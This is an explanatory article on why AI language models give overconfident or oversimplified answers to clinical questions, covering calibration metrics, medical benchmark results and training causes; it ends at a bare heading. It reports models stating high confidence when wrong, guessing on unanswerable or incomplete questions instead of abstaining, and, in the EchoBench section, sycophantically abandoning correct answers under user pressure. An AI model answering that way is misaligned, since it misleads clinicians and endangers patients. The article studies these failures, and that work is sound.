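# Overconfident and Oversimplified AI Answers to Complex Medical Questions, and How Clinicians Should Calibrate Their Trust

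## How language models answer clinical questions, and what calibrated trust means

A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, is an AI system that developers train first to continue text and then to answer questions and follow instructions. Clinicians now ask these systems medical questions every day, such as which antibiotic suits a patient with a penicillin allergy, what could explain a fever that has lasted three weeks, or whether to stop a blood thinner before surgery. The answers are right often enough that a clinician who ignores them would miss useful information. Some are wrong but usually read as well as the right ones. Others are correct but leave out an exception or a warning that a careful specialist would have added. The clinician has to decide, often within minutes, how much to rely on the answer for a particular patient.

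### From question to answer

An LLM writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The model computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one, given the text so far. Software picks one of the likelier tokens and appends it, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. If a clinician asks about first-line treatment for an uncomplicated bladder infection in a woman who is not pregnant, "nitrofurantoin" will be a probable word because many guidelines and textbooks in the training data continue similar sentences that way. No step in this process looks up the drug in a formulary. The model's medical knowledge is stored in its weights, billions of numbers that were adjusted during training and stay fixed while the model answers. The probabilities it computes are for the next word, and they don't estimate whether the medical claim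 is true.

A language model generates text the same way for a disease that fills whole textbooks and for one with a dozen case reports. Its answer about the rare disease can be just as fluent but give the wrong dose. A false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. So-called reasoning models, of which OpenAI's o1 was an early example, write intermediate text (a chain of thought) before the answer. They then generate the answer from both that text and the question, which tends to help on problems with several steps.

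A plain chatbot answers from its weights alone. A retrieval system first searches a collection of journal papers and guidelines and puts the best-matching passages into the model's input, and the model writes an answer that continues from them. OpenEvidence, an American platform for clinicians, attaches references to published research and to guidelines from medical societies, according to Arab48's *دراسة أميركية تكشف اتساع استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي بين الأطباء* (2026). Retrieval can bring in a guideline newer than the training data, and the clinician can open the source. But the search may miss the relevant trial or return one that excluded patients like the clinician's, and the model's summary may omit the exclusion. Many general chatbots now search the web too, so it helps to check whether a given answer came with sources and whether those sources support it.

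### Who asks, and about what

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) drew responses from 1,692 US physicians in January and February. Of those who answered the question about AI use, 72% reported at least one use in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The association's headline figure of 81% also includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offers. The most common use was summarizing medical research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. Only 17% reported using AI to assist with diagnosis. These figures are self-reported and cover note-writing and billing tools as well as systems that answer clinical questions.

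Usage logs give a firmer count for one product, OpenEvidence. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital analysed 271 million queries that 952,008 clinicians sent to it between January 2024 and June 2026, according to TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* Monthly active users rose from 355 to 703,265 over that period. The company supplied the data and employs three of the co-authors, which matters less for a count of queries than for a claim about quality.

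Treatment and management made up 33.1% of physicians' queries and diagnosis 13.9%. Arab48 reports that the share of queries outside the physician's own specialty ranged from 35% among oncologists and haematologists to 88% among emergency physicians. The emergency figure must partly reflect how broad emergency work is, but a doctor who asks about an unfamiliar field is the least likely to notice a mistake in the answer.

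In a poll of 1,000 doctors in Russia and Belarus in September and October 2026, 59% said they used AI at work and 26.5% said they used it on complex cases, according to niasam.ru's *Уже почти 60% российских врачей применяют ИИ*. The most popular tools were general-purpose ones, led by the AI features of ordinary search engines, followed by the chatbots DeepSeek and ChatGPT.

### What makes a clinical question complex

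A 78-year-old woman has atrial fibrillation, chronic kidney disease and an ulcer that bled two months ago. Her doctor wants to know whether to start an anticoagulant. An exam question based on her case would include every fact needed to answer it and offer five options, one of them correct.

The real question is incomplete, because nobody has recorded her current weight or whether she takes ibuprofen for her knees. A good answer would include questions about both, or explain how the advice changes with each possibility. Advice that is correct for each of her diseases alone can also be wrong for the three together. The fibrillation raises her risk of stroke, which is a reason to give the drug, but the ulcer is a reason to delay it, and the kidney disease affects which drug and what dose to use.

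Guidelines may not settle the matter either, because they sometimes disagree. The main American cardiology societies, for instance, aim for a blood pressure below 130/80 in most adults, while the American Academy of Family Physicians recommends a standard target below 140/90. An answer that presents either target as the accepted one reports that guideline correctly but misleads the doctor about whether experts agree. The doctor also already has the diagnosis and needs to decide how to manage it. Two competent cardiologists could start the drug at different times and both defend their choice, and the decision may depend on the patient's own fear of a stroke or of another bleed.

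### The case for taking the answers seriously

The best-known recent evidence is *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 30 April 2026). The researchers gave OpenAI's o1-preview five sets of written cases (vignettes) and compared its answers with those of earlier models and, for the most part, with physicians' scores from previous studies. They then tested the full o1 model on real emergency records.

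The hardest vignettes were 143 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model's differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the findings, included the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of cases, and its first suggestion was correct in 52%. The journal's cases are public, so the model's training data might have included some of them. The list included the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of cases published before the training data ended and 73.5% of those published after, a difference that chance could easily produce. Memorisation is therefore an unlikely explanation for the model's accuracy, though still possible.

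On five management vignettes, with scoring rules agreed by 25 physician experts, o1-preview earned a median of 89% of the points, GPT-4 earned 42%, and physicians with conventional resources 34%. On six diagnostic vignettes, GPT-4 had earned 92% and physicians with conventional resources 74%. The samples are small, and the percentages are not directly comparable because the scoring rules differ. Still, GPT-4 earned nearly all the points on diagnosis and fewer than half on management, so clinicians who ask mostly about treatment should not rely on a model's diagnostic score. Peter Brodeur, the study's co-first author, said in eWeek's *OpenAI's o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* that a model could name the right diagnosis and also suggest unnecessary tests that expose the patient to harm.

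The emergency experiment used the records of 76 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The o1 model and two attending physicians each listed up to five possible diagnoses at three points in each patient's stay. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing the source of each one. The table gives the share of lists that contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

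| Point in the stay | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The triage row corresponds to 51 patients for the model and 42 and 38 for the two doctors. By admission, the model's lead over the better doctor had shrunk to two patients. The blinding worked well. When asked to guess the source of each list, one grader answered "can't tell" 83.6% of the time and the other 94.4%.

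The study's design limits what can be concluded from those numbers. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes the method in more detail. The study included only patients whom the hospital later admitted, so it cannot show how well a model identifies the dangerous case among many people who can safely go home. The two graders had also determined each patient's final diagnosis from the full record. The later records already contained the treating doctors' reasoning. The model and the two physicians saw the same notes, so the comparison between them is still valid, but the absolute scores partly reflect the work of the people who examined the patient.

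Both comparison doctors were internists, so in *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, on youcanknowthings, the emergency medicine resident Kristen Panthagani objected to headlines claiming that the model had beaten emergency doctors. She also objected to the measure, because an emergency doctor's first list deliberately favours conditions that could kill, even when something harmless is more likely. A better measure would be how often each list misses a deadly diagnosis. The study has some data on a different set of vignettes, where o1-preview showed no significant advantage over GPT-4, attending physicians or residents in naming the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. The objection to the measure seems the most important, because it concerns errors that could kill patients.

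In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield raised another gap in the study. It does not analyze where the model fails, for instance whether its errors cluster among elderly patients or those with unusual presentations. A doctor looking at one triage list cannot tell from the average whether it is one of the 51 good ones or the other 25.

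The result is still impressive. Adam Rodman, one of the senior authors, told Narang in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* that the basic claim is that diagnostic performance holds up on real clinical data and is not a by-product of tidy vignettes. He added that the models do well with information that a physician has gathered and selected, but poorly at the rest of the investigation. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) describes a stronger claim, made in an August 2026 opinion piece in *JAMA* co-written by the former White House health adviser Zeke Emanuel. The piece argued that generative AI rivals or outperforms doctors at five cognitive tasks, including diagnosis and choosing treatment. Brodeur and colleagues' data support part of that claim, but only for written cases. They did not test whether patients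 fare better when doctors use the model, and they call for prospective trials.

The model's age also matters. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, about 19 months before the *Science* paper appeared, and newer models had replaced it by then. Published clinical studies generally trail the newest models by a year or more. A current model would probably score higher on the same tasks, as o1-preview outscored GPT-4 on management, but any particular weakness may remain. For example, Brodeur and colleagues found no robust gain from GPT-4 to o1-preview on the cannot-miss diagnoses. Findings about how doctors react to wrong advice will probably stay relevant longer than accuracy figures, because doctors have changed less than the models.

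### The vocabulary of trust

Six terms describe how an answer's reliability relates to what a clinician does with it.

- *Calibration* is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Of 50 diagnoses that a well-calibrated model gives at 80% confidence, about 40 are right.
- *Discrimination* is how well a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. A model discriminates well if it attaches 90% to the pneumonias it identifies correctly and 55% to the heart failure it mistakes for pneumonia.
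- An *omission* is clinically important content missing from an answer whose other statements may all be true. An answer gives the correct starting dose of an ACE inhibitor and leaves out the potassium check.
- *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny, or to miss what it fails to flag. A resident reads "no acute changes" in an automated ECG report and never looks at the tracing, which shows a heart attack.
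- An *override* is a clinician's decision to reject or change the AI's recommendation. A doctor declines the metformin that a model suggests because the patient's kidneys are failing.
- *Calibrated trust* is trust that matches how reliable the AI is on the kind of question at hand. A paediatrician relies on a model for lists of possible diagnoses, where it has served her well, and checks every dose it gives, because she has caught errors there.

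A model's confidence scores can be well calibrated without discriminating between right and wrong answers. If a model is right on 80% of questions and attaches 80% confidence to every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but its score doesn't help a doctor find the one answer in five to reject.

Calibrated trust is a property of the clinician's judgement, and a clinician can trust a model too much or too little. The paediatrician who stopped using the model after one bad dose would avoid its errors but also lose its good lists. Overriding the model's advice helps the patient when the advice is wrong and harms the patient when it is right. Calibrated trust should lead to what researchers call appropriate reliance, which means following the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

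Few studies measure that behaviour. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI of all kinds, and only 57 of them measured trust explicitly. Most of those (41) asked clinicians how much they trusted the system, while six used a measure that linked trust to whether the AI was correct. If a hospital reports that its doctors trust a new tool more after training, that doesn't show whether they have become better at telling its good answers from its bad ones.

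## Stated confidence compared with accuracy

A clinician who doubts a chatbot's answer can ask how sure it is, and it will often give a figure such as 90%. The model generates that figure the same way it generates the rest of its text, so the answers it marks as 90% certain may not be correct 90% of the time. To check, researchers give a model hundreds of exam questions, ask it to state its confidence in each answer, and compare the stated confidence with how often the answers are correct.

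### Three measures

Suppose a model gives $n$ answers. Let $c_i$ be the confidence it states for answer $i$, from 0 to 1, and let $y_i$ be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures calibration. Researchers sort the answers into $M$ bins by confidence, usually ten of equal width, and compare accuracy with average confidence inside each bin $B_m$:

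$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

An expected calibration error (ECE) of 0 means perfect calibration. ECE measures the size of each gap between confidence and accuracy but not its direction, so researchers usually report overconfidence separately, as average confidence minus accuracy.

The *Brier score* is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

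$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

It runs from 0, which is perfect, to 1. A model that states 50% every time scores 0.25.

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half. If $R$ and $W$ are the sets of right and wrong answers, and $n_R$ and $n_W$ their sizes, then

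$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_R\, n_W}\sum_{i \in R}\sum_{j \in W}\Bigl(\mathbb{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[c_i = c_j]\Bigr)$$

A score of 1 means that every right answer outranks every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

A model that states 90% confidence for each of 100 answers and gets 70 of them right has an ECE of 0.20, because all the answers fall into one bin, where confidence exceeds accuracy by 20 points. Its Brier score is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. Its AUROC is 0.5, because every correct answer has the same stated confidence as every incorrect one. The table compares this with two other ways of assigning confidence to the same 100 answers.

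| Confidence stated | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all 100 answers | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% for all 100 answers | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 90% for 50 answers (45 right), 50% for the other 50 (25 right) | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |

Suppose a model answers 100 medical questions, states 90% confidence in each answer, and gets 70 right. Lowering every confidence figure to 70% removes the calibration error, but a doctor still can't tell which 30 answers to reject. The model would be just as well calibrated if it marked half its answers 90% and half 50%, and each group's accuracy matched its figure. A doctor who double-checked only the answers marked 50% would then catch 25 of the 30 errors.

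Real systems show the same difference. *Jev in Medicine*, a preprint by Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol with Jev, a model that assigns a probability to each option it is given instead of writing text. On 915 difficult diagnostic cases with four options each, the two had similar expected calibration error, or ECE (0.084 for GPT-6 Sol and 0.105 for Jev, a difference that chance could explain). A hospital that compared them on ECE alone would have missed the differences in AUROC (0.768 for GPT-6 Sol and 0.645 for Jev) and in accuracy among answers with at least 90% confidence (91% and 76%).

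ECE also becomes crude when a model states nearly the same high confidence every time, because almost all the answers fall into one bin. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), which tested models on questions about medical images, cautions that ECE can be inadequate for severely overconfident models.

### Confidence in right and wrong answers

*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 655 questions from 2023 licensing exams in internal medicine, obstetrics and gynaecology, psychiatry, paediatrics and general surgery. GPT-4 rephrased each question twice, which brought the total to 1,965, including the originals. For each question, the models had to divide 100% confidence among four answer options.

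The 12 models' stated confidence averaged 76.1% when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. The largest gaps in the published table were 5.9 points for Llama-3-70B and 5.4 for GPT-4o, while Qwen2-7B was slightly more confident when it was wrong. Weaker models also tended to state higher confidence. GPT-3.5 averaged 82% confidence and 49% accuracy, while GPT-4o averaged 63% confidence and 74% accuracy. GPT-4o was therefore underconfident on this test, but its confidence was barely higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

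Naderi and colleagues found much the same with 48 models and 300 questions in the style of the gastroenterology board exam. The best-calibrated models, o1-preview, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had Brier scores of 0.15 to 0.2 and an AUROC of about 0.6. A model that is right on 80% of questions and always states 80% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.16, within the same range, even though its stated confidence would be the same for right and wrong answers. An AUROC of 0.6 means that when a right answer is paired with a wrong one, the wrong one has the higher stated confidence about four times in ten.

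A model's stated confidence also depends on how researchers ask for it. GPT-4o was underconfident when it had to divide 100% among the options. When Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, asked it for one figure per answer on a different set of exam questions, it averaged 91% confidence and 78% accuracy. The different questions may explain part of the reversal, but the format probably does too. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) added up the confidence that models assigned to each of four mutually exclusive options on non-medical questions. The total should be 100%, but it was between 135% and 243% when the researchers presented the options as a user's answers, and between 198% and 315% when they presented them as the model's own. A clinician who asks a model "how sure are you?" is asking for a single figure about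 the model's own answer, which is the format most likely to produce a high one.

Later models look better calibrated. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) drew 100 questions from each of 20 specialties in MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical exam questions. They asked six models to answer each question and then, in a second prompt, to rate their confidence from 0 to 100.

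| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 came second on accuracy and fifth on calibration, so a hospital can't infer one from the other. The low expected calibration errors (ECE) at the top of the table partly reflect an easy exam. If GPT-5 had stated 95% confidence on every question, its ECE would have been about 0.04, lower than its actual ECE. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* found no significant correlation between confidence and accuracy for GPT-5 (ρ = −0.09) or Gemini 2.5.

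Discrimination seems to have improved since. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026), a preprint, reports an AUROC of 0.819 for GPT-5.5 on 1,373 medical exam questions, compared with 0.582 for the small model gpt-4.1-nano. On the same questions, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho measured 0.801 for GPT-6 Sol in a single run that they call preliminary. The values for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Sol are well above the 0.6 of the older models, though the older models were tested on different exams.

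Even so, doctors would find the confidence figures hard to use when treating patients. GPT-6 Sol gave a confidence of at least 90% for 93.2% of its answers, including 180 of its 237 errors. A doctor who trusted all of those answers would have accepted about three-quarters of the errors. When the stated confidence was between 80% and 90%, only 41.1% of the answers were correct, so a doctor should have treated a figure of 85% from this model as a warning.

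Figures that a model computes internally, such as the probability of the token that names its chosen option, often predict whether its answer is correct slightly better than the percentage it writes. On 2,487 US exam questions, *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports Brier scores (lower is better) from 0.10 (GPT-4o) to 0.42 (Phi-3-Mini) for stated confidence and from 0.09 to 0.35 for token probabilities.

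### The hard-easy effect

Averages over a whole exam hide a pattern that matters more to clinicians. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions, none of them a medical exam, using a preregistered analysis plan. The sets included trivia, science questions, reading comprehension and logic puzzles from the US law school admission test.

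Overall, the models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. They were clearly overconfident on the logic puzzles, where they got only 58.6% right. On the science and reading questions, which were easy for them, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

Question sets differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers also built LifeEval, a test that varies difficulty while keeping the task the same. The model is given a person's sex and current age and predicts the age at which they will die. It then states its confidence that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the true age at death. The actual probability comes from US life tables.

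For the one-year margin, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, and their actual probability of being right was 9.6%. For the 20-year margin, their average confidence was 80.5%, and the actual probability was 92.0%. The models adjusted their confidence to the difficulty of the task, but far too little, since it rose by only 46 percentage points as the task became easier while the probability of being right rose by 82.

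Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are also overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. The simplest explanation, which doesn't involve vanity, is that confidence is a noisy measure of accuracy and so stays closer to the middle of the scale than accuracy does.

Models marketed as reasoning models did much better on LifeEval. Their confidence correlated with the true probability at 0.94, compared with 0.48 for ordinary chat models, and their average ECE was 0.037, compared with 0.150. It is unclear how much of this advantage would carry over to medicine. Life expectancy can be calculated from a table that the models may have seen in training, but there is no such table for a doctor's question about a rare vasculitis.

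Boie and colleagues' medical results are consistent with a hard-easy effect. Of the 20 specialties, social and preventive medicine had the lowest accuracy and the worst calibration, with an average ECE of 0.141 and systematic overconfidence. Skin disease had the highest accuracy and the best calibration, with an average ECE of 0.041. However, the researchers did not rate the difficulty of the questions. The exact ranking is also uncertain, because 100 questions per specialty is a small sample to split into ten bins.

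Doctors rarely need help with the questions that are easy for models. They tend to consult a model when a case is unusual or outside their field, so overconfidence is probably greater on the questions they ask than it is when measured over a whole exam.

### Questions that have no right answer

Sometimes the best reply is to decline to answer, which researchers call abstention. *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for abstention called MetaMedQA. The scores above for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Sol come from its 1,373 questions. Each question has four ordinary options plus "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer". The correct choice is "None of the above" for 115 questions and "I don't know or cannot answer" for another 162, which are either defective or about an organ that doesn't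 exist.

Griot and colleagues tested 12 models, and all of them did poorly at recognising unanswerable questions. The models gave confident answers even when the correct option was absent. GPT-4o chose "I don't know" for 3.7% of the unanswerable questions, and for 44% to 52% when the prompt warned that some questions might be unanswerable.

Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho gave no such warning, and GPT-6 Sol chose "I don't know" for 8.6% of the unanswerable questions. It picked "None of the above" in 73.9% of the cases where that was correct, and scored 94.6% on questions with an ordinary correct option. These rates imply that about 148 of its 237 errors, and so most of its apparent overconfidence on this benchmark, came from answering when it should have said "I don't know".

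GPT-5.5 abstained on 56.2% of the same unanswerable questions, although it is the older model. The most likely reason is the prompt. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* required the model to state with each answer whether it needed more information, which may have worked as a hint. An abstention rate therefore depends on the instructions as well as the model, so a hospital that changes the instructions should measure the rate again.

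*Could you be wrong* (2025) disputes the conclusion that models lack insight into their own limits. In its test, ChatGPT chose an answer to a question about the invented organ. When then asked "could you be wrong?", it replied that the organ was fictional and listed other reasons for doubt. The objection is fair about what the model can recognise, and exams do push any candidate to pick an answer. The result is less reassuring for a clinician, who sees the first answer and would need to know when to ask the second question.

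Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested how five models handled missing information, using 500 MedMCQA questions. They first added warnings to the prompt, ranging from a note that some details might be incomplete to a statement that the information might be insufficient for a definite diagnosis. The warnings had little effect on the models' confidence. GPT-4o's fell from 90.9% with no warning to 89.5% with the strongest one, and GPT-5's fell from 80.9% to 79.8%.

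The paper's criticism that the models failed to register uncertainty seems too harsh. The researchers had removed nothing from the questions, and accuracy stayed about the same for most of the models, so a well-calibrated model had no reason to become less confident. GPT-4o's fault was instead that it was too confident to begin with. GPT-5 was not overconfident, since its accuracy was 82.8%.

Their other experiment is more telling. They deleted the correct option and put "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" in its place.

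| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Average confidence | Wrong with high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 86.3% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 87.1% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 69.1% | 18.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.8% | 99.8% | 76.0% |

GPT-5 abstained half as often as GPT-4o, yet it made fewer than half as many high-confidence errors, because its confidence dropped by about 12 points when the right answer was missing from the options. A doctor who saw only the chosen options would prefer GPT-4o, but might prefer GPT-5 after also seeing the confidence figures. The published figures for the remaining model, Llama-3-8B, contradict each other.

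The replacement option also fits the situation badly. A model that knows the diagnosis but doesn't see it in the list has enough information, so "None of the above" would be the accurate reply. GPT-6 Sol reached 73.9% with that wording, which suggests that the replacement option's wording caused part of the low abstention in this experiment, though GPT-6 Sol is also a newer model.

A model's confidence can fall appropriately when a case is missing evidence. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) used 45 artificial vignettes in which the patient had either probable Alzheimer-type decline or cognitive impairment from depression. The vignettes varied in the strength of the evidence, and some left out a key item, such as the history from a relative or the cognitive test results. In cases moderately favouring Alzheimer-type decline, gpt-4.1-nano's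 average confidence was 85% with clear information and 69% with items missing. Its AUROC across all cases with a correct diagnosis was 0.876.

The same model scored only 0.582 on MetaMedQA, so its discrimination depends heavily on the material. Choosing between two diagnoses when the evidence varies along one dimension is much simpler than taking an exam that covers all of medicine. Even in the two-diagnosis task, when moderate evidence for Alzheimer-type decline came with conflicting signs of depression, the model was right in only four of nine trials, yet its confidence averaged 73%. Nine trials from three vignettes are weak evidence on their own, but a doctor might want a second opinion on exactly this kind of patient, an elderly person with both low mood and memory loss.

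Models can also misjudge inconclusive research. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho gave 500 abstracts of medical studies, without their conclusions, to GPT-6 Sol and asked whether the evidence supported "yes", "no" or "maybe". Experts had labelled 55 of the abstracts "maybe", and the model answered "maybe" for about a quarter of those.

### From exam questions to free text

Nearly all the results so far come from multiple-choice questions, but clinicians usually ask questions without listing possible answers. On DiagnosisArena, the source of the 915 diagnostic cases above, OpenAI's o1 chose the right diagnosis in 61.9% of cases when given four options, but gave the right diagnosis in only 31.1% when it had to write its own. Multiple-choice accuracy can therefore greatly overstate how well a model would answer a clinician's question. Whether confidence also falls without options is less well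 studied, but the hard-easy effect suggests that it would not fall enough to match the drop in accuracy.

A written answer also contains many claims, such as a diagnosis, a drug, a dose and a date for the next blood test. A single confidence percentage can't show that the drug is right and the dose is wrong. Most clinicians won't ask for a percentage anyway, and will judge the model's confidence from the wording.

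*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested five open-weight models on 142 factual questions, some general and some specialist, asking each question once in full and once without the detail that identified its subject. A clinical equivalent would be to ask for the maximum daily dose without naming the drug. The models asked for clarification on 33.7% of the incomplete questions and answered the rest. Their error rate rose from 39.1% on the full questions to 52.0% on the incomplete ones, and the wording of their answers did not show which were guesses. The questions were not clinical vignettes, and the strongest commercial models might ask for clarification more often.

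Models can learn, or at least be instructed, to ask more questions. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) describes BODHI, a framework that makes a model more willing to hedge and to ask for missing context. Maximin Lange of King's College London and colleagues published it in *BMJ Health & Care Informatics* in March 2026. With BODHI, one model asked an appropriate clarifying question in 97% of cases, up from under 8%, and another did so in about 74%, up from none. The low starting rates mean that neither model was likely to point out a gap in a case unless its instructions prompted it to. The researchers have tested the framework only on vignettes, and doctors on a busy shift might soon tire of a system that asked about every case.

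Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE) is a benchmark of medical images that compares recent models with humans and scores confidence directly. It comes from CRASH Lab, a research group on AI in healthcare. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) describes the cases as deliberately difficult ones that separate novices from experts. In September 2025, every major model did worse than radiology trainees on the first version's 50 cases, but Gemini 3.0 Pro later overtook the trainees, according to CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*.

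The second version has 200 cases, and The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports results for 16 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro. Each answer carries a confidence from 0 to 4, and "I don't know" is allowed. A right answer given with high confidence earns full points, and the scoring penalises overconfidence. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best model 758. The radiologists earned less than half the maximum, which shows how hard the cases are, so neither score describes performance on an ordinary chest X-ray. The score also combines accuracy and confidence, so it doesn't show whether the models trail because they misread more images than radiologists do or because they are more confident about the images they misread. The second fault would be harder for a clinician to notice.

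## Why training produces confident answers

Researchers usually give four reasons why models sound surer than they should: models learn from text written in an assured tone, people who rate their answers may prefer confident ones, most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", and models tend to accept the assumptions in a question. The last has the most direct experimental support, because researchers have planted false details in questions and counted the errors that followed. Researchers have also shown mathematically that ordinary scoring rewards guessing, but not how much of a model's overconfidence this causes. The explanations based on tone and human ratings are plausible but have less evidence.

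### Learning from medical text

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to continue text. A textbook sentence might read "the treatment of choice is doxycycline", with no indication of how sure the author was. Authors who don't know a dose usually leave it out instead of admitting they don't know it. A model trained on such sentences will write similar ones, whether or not it has the facts right. This explanation is hard to test, because a proper test would need a second model trained on the same facts in more hesitant prose.

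The errors themselves have a firmer explanation. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that pretraining leads to false statements even if every sentence in the training data is true. Their proof compares writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them. Take an equal mix of true statements and random false ones, and count the model as accepting a statement if it assigns it more than a certain probability. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of statements that the model sorts wrongly (iiv stands for "is it valid"), and $\text{err}$ is the share of false statements in what it writes, then

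$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration, which pretraining tends to make small. A person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so the fraction is tiny too. A model that can't distinguish true birthdays from false ones will misclassify about half of them, and nearly every birthday it generates will be wrong.

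For facts that follow no pattern, the error rate should be at least about as high as the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% wrong. This is because the share that appears once is a good estimate of how often the model will be asked about a fact that wasn't in its training data. The paper doesn't discuss drug doses, but a dose that appears only in a single case report is like an obscure birthday. The standard dose of amoxicillin appears in thousands of documents, so a model will rarely get it wrong.

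A pretrained model can write sentences that sound too confident without being overconfident in the statistical sense, because the probabilities it computes are often well calibrated.

### Training on human ratings

After pretraining, developers commonly ask people to compare pairs of answers. They train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer, and then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores higher. If raters prefer "this is a viral infection" to "this is probably viral, but a stiff neck would change that", the language model learns to drop the warning. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports, citing earlier work rather than its own experiment, that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers and that reward models therefore give such answers higher scores.

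The best-known evidence that later training can harm calibration comes from OpenAI's 2023 test of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint. The model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers reward some answers over others, and worse afterwards. The test used the probabilities GPT-4 computed for the options, not confidence it stated in words. It also compared the model before and after the whole stage, so it can't show that raters' preference for confident answers caused the decline. Several newer models state their confidence more accurately than GPT-4o did, so any harm from this stage is not permanent.

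Training on human ratings also removes some errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Raters can probably recognise a popular myth more easily than a wrong dose for a rare disease, which may be partly why errors like the wrong dose remain.

Raters may also reward agreement, since most people like to hear that they are right. Researchers call a model's excessive agreement with its user sycophancy. The review *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* describes EchoBench, a benchmark in which a user confidently insists on a wrong answer about a medical image. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best commercial model tested, abandoned a correct answer in 45.98% of trials, and GPT-4.1 did so in 59.15%. Some models built for medicine exceeded 95%, partly because they failed to follow instructions at all. Models gave in most often when the user claimed to be a senior physician.

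Those models date from early 2025, and EchoBench measures agreement but doesn't show which part of training caused it. Still, a consultant who tells a model her title and suspected diagnosis may get a less independent opinion than a student who gives only the findings.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

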